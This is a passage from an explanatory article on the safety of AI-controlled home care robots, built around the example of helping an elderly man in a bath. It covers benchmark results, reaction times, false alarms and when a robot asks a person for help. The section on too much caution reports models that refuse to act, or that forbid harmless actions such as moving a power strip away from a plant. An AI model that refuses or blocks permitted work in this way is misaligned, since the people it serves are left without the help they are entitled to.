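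Results also vary widely between models. *LEASH* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots, and reports that six models caused harm in 9.06% to 76.92% of cases. Adding a safety layer that checks the robot's behaviour at three points reduced the harm. However, the three checks use the same safety policy as the planner, so they could all miss a danger that the policy doesn't cover.

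A good score on one safety test may not predict a good score on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Those benchmarks mostly concern software agents, so this is only indirect evidence about robots, but it is a reason to distrust a robot's score on any single safety test.

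### Acting in time

If the man's feet shoot out from under him and his hips drop 0.9 m in free fall, he hits the tub after:

t = √(2 × 0.9 / 9.81) ≈ 0.43 seconds

A real slip usually takes longer, because his legs and the side of the bath slow him down. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error of 0.75 seconds is longer than this fall. The model also had the advantage of seeing the whole clip before judging the last moment to step in, whereas a robot must decide before it knows how the scene ends.

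ER 2 has a mean error of 0.96 seconds when finding key moments in video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The two figures come from different tests, so they are not evidence that models have got worse. Errors of this size can be acceptable when pouring coffee but too large when someone is falling.

The model can also miss an event that happens between the images it receives. According to Utomo, the live version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second. At that rate, a fall lasting 0.43 seconds would begin and end between two images 57% of the time. In *VoLo* (2026), an AI model that directs a robot arm checks the scene once every five seconds, so it would receive no image of the same fall 91% of the time.

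Many simulated tests don't reveal this problem because the simulated world stops while the model computes its next action. RT-Safe, a test on routes through a simulated city, compares a paused world with one that keeps moving. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that on hard routes, collisions were about 12 times as common in the moving world. The share of runs that succeeded without a safety violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, although the models finished about as many tasks as in the paused world. The survey also reports that GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, solved 23 of 54 tasks with changing surroundings when the simulation paused and 17 when it kept running.

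Leading models take seconds to tens of seconds to make each decision, so a bathing robot cannot rely on one to catch the man if he falls. The survey proposes a separate monitor that tracks the person, the robot and the room at a high rate and can trigger a protective reaction under fixed rules without waiting for the main model. During the bath, the monitor could use the speed of the man's hips and the load on the robot's arms, which sensors can measure hundreds of times a second. The main model would still be useful for dangers that develop over minutes, such as a cooling bath or a towel on a heater.

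Jindal and colleagues distinguish models that tend to step in just before the moment people chose from those that tend to step in just after it. A robot that steps in earlier prevents more falls, but it also grabs more men who were only sitting down.

### The cost of too much caution

A robot can avoid nearly all harmful actions by refusing to act. In ASIMOV-2.0's image tests, a model that pointed to nothing would never break a limit, so a low violation rate means little unless the model also finds the objects it is allowed to touch. Jindal and colleagues found no significant loss of pointing accuracy in the model they trained.

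In IS-Bench, telling models to reason about safety step by step made them safer but often stopped them from completing the task. The models tested included GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, so newer ones may do better at both. Similarly, *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots miss risks when they concentrate on the task and find risks where there are none when they concentrate on safety.

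The test is designed to expose both errors. It pairs each of 329 images of real scenes with an action. In one kind of scene, a plant stands above a power strip. Watering the plant is dangerous, but moving the power strip away is safe, and so is watering once the strip is gone. A model that raises an alarm whenever it sees a power strip will correctly allow watering when the strip is gone, but it will also forbid moving the strip away, which would remove the danger. In the bathroom, the equivalent mistake would be refusing to move a hairdryer off the edge of the bath because hairdryers near water are dangerous.

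None of the 11 open models compared was right more than half the time about whether the action was risky. Choi and colleagues then trained two small models as separate safety checkers, using 15,100 pairs of images and actions, many of them harmless. These checkers did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised far fewer false alarms. Training on harmless cases seems sensible for any robot that has to be useful as well as safe.

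Even infrequent false alarms can cancel out the benefit of a checker. In one analysis in the Grid Robotics survey, the robot is assumed to stop and start again after every alarm. Even an ideal failure detector would then waste more time than it saved if false alarms occurred in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of cases. That calculation concerns lost time. If a missed failure could break the man's hip, more false alarms would be worth accepting while he is sitting down, but fewer while he is hanging over the rim, because stopping there is itself dangerous.

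### A year of missed hazards

The following illustration uses assumed figures to show what a small error rate means over a year. Suppose a home robot makes 200 decisions a day that could affect the man's safety, and that 1% of them involve a real hazard. That is two hazards a day, or 730 a year. If the robot recognises 92.3% of them, the average score for naming injuries in ASIMOV-2.0's text scenarios, it misses:

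730 × 0.077 ≈ 56 hazards a year

Most missed hazards would not hurt anyone. If one in 20 leads to an injury, the man would suffer about three injuries a year. If the robot caught 75% of hazards, the rate at which ER 2 refused unsafe tasks, it would miss about 180 a year and injure him about nine times. Neither rate was measured in a bathroom, and force limits and other safeguards would prevent some of these injuries.

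The robot also makes 198 harmless decisions a day. If it wrongly stops at 2% of them, it makes about 1,445 needless stops a year, or four a day. It stops for a real hazard about 674 times a year. About two in three stops are therefore false alarms, and the man may learn to tell the robot to carry on without first checking for a hazard himself.

To miss only one hazard a year, the robot would need a miss rate of about 0.14%. To show with 95% confidence that the robot was that reliable, its maker would have to test it on about 2,200 hazardous cases without a single miss. ASIMOV-2.0's text scenarios include 41 actions that increase the risk. Benchmarks of this size are far too small to establish that a care robot is safe, although they can reveal that a model is unsafe.

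### Asking a person

A robot that is unsure can ask the man, a carer or a remote operator. Asking only works if the robot recognises that it is unsure, and models are still poor at that. In AbstainEQA, a test that includes questions that can't be answered from what the robot has observed, the best of the leading models identified 42.79% of the unanswerable questions, while people identified 91.17%. A robot with the same weakness might guess, rather than ask, whether the man has taken his evening pill.

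*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) cites KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) that gives the robot a rule for when to ask. It works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each one a probability.
2. The developers run the model on example situations with known answers. They choose a threshold so that the correct action is among those above it in, say, 90% of situations.
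3. In use, the robot acts if only one action is above the threshold, and asks a person if there are several.

Suppose the man has stiffened, and the model gives "continue the lift" a probability of 0.55, "pause" 0.35 and "release his arm" 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, two actions remain, so the robot asks him. The method mathematically guarantees how often the correct action will be among the remaining options, but only for situations like the developers' examples. A 90% guarantee still allows the correct action to be missing in up to one situation in ten, which is far too many for a lift. A lower threshold reduces that number but makes the robot ask more often.

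The person who answers the robot's question can sometimes also help it carry out the task. In Google DeepMind's own tests, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely, and 60.0% when it directed the robot's own movement model. Utomo suggests the person makes up for unclear instructions and recovers from bad grasps. A remote carer who took over a difficult lift might do the same, if the connection was fast enough.

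Asking makes sense when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from the delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the man does not want to be lifted, and that lifting him against his will would lower his utility by 0.1. The expected loss from lifting him without asking is 0.01. If the annoyance of being asked would lower his utility by only 0.001, the robot should ask.

During a possible slip, the calculation instead favours acting at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he is falling, and that a broken hip counts as a loss of 0.8 and a needless catch as a loss of 0.05. Waiting for an answer has an expected loss of 0.4, while catching him at once has an expected loss of 0.025, so the robot should catch him even though there is an even chance that he isn't falling.

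A maker can reduce the number of such guesses by having the robot resolve uncertainties before the lift. While the man is still sitting in the bath, the robot can ask whether he is ready, ask a carer to look at an unfamiliar object on the floor, or postpone the lift. Once his feet have left the tub floor, the robot needs a default action that does not depend on understanding the scene, such as supporting his weight and lowering him to the nearest stable seat. This is safe only if the seat is safe, so before each lift the robot has to check that the stool is dry and that the bath water, which he might be lowered back into, is not scalding.
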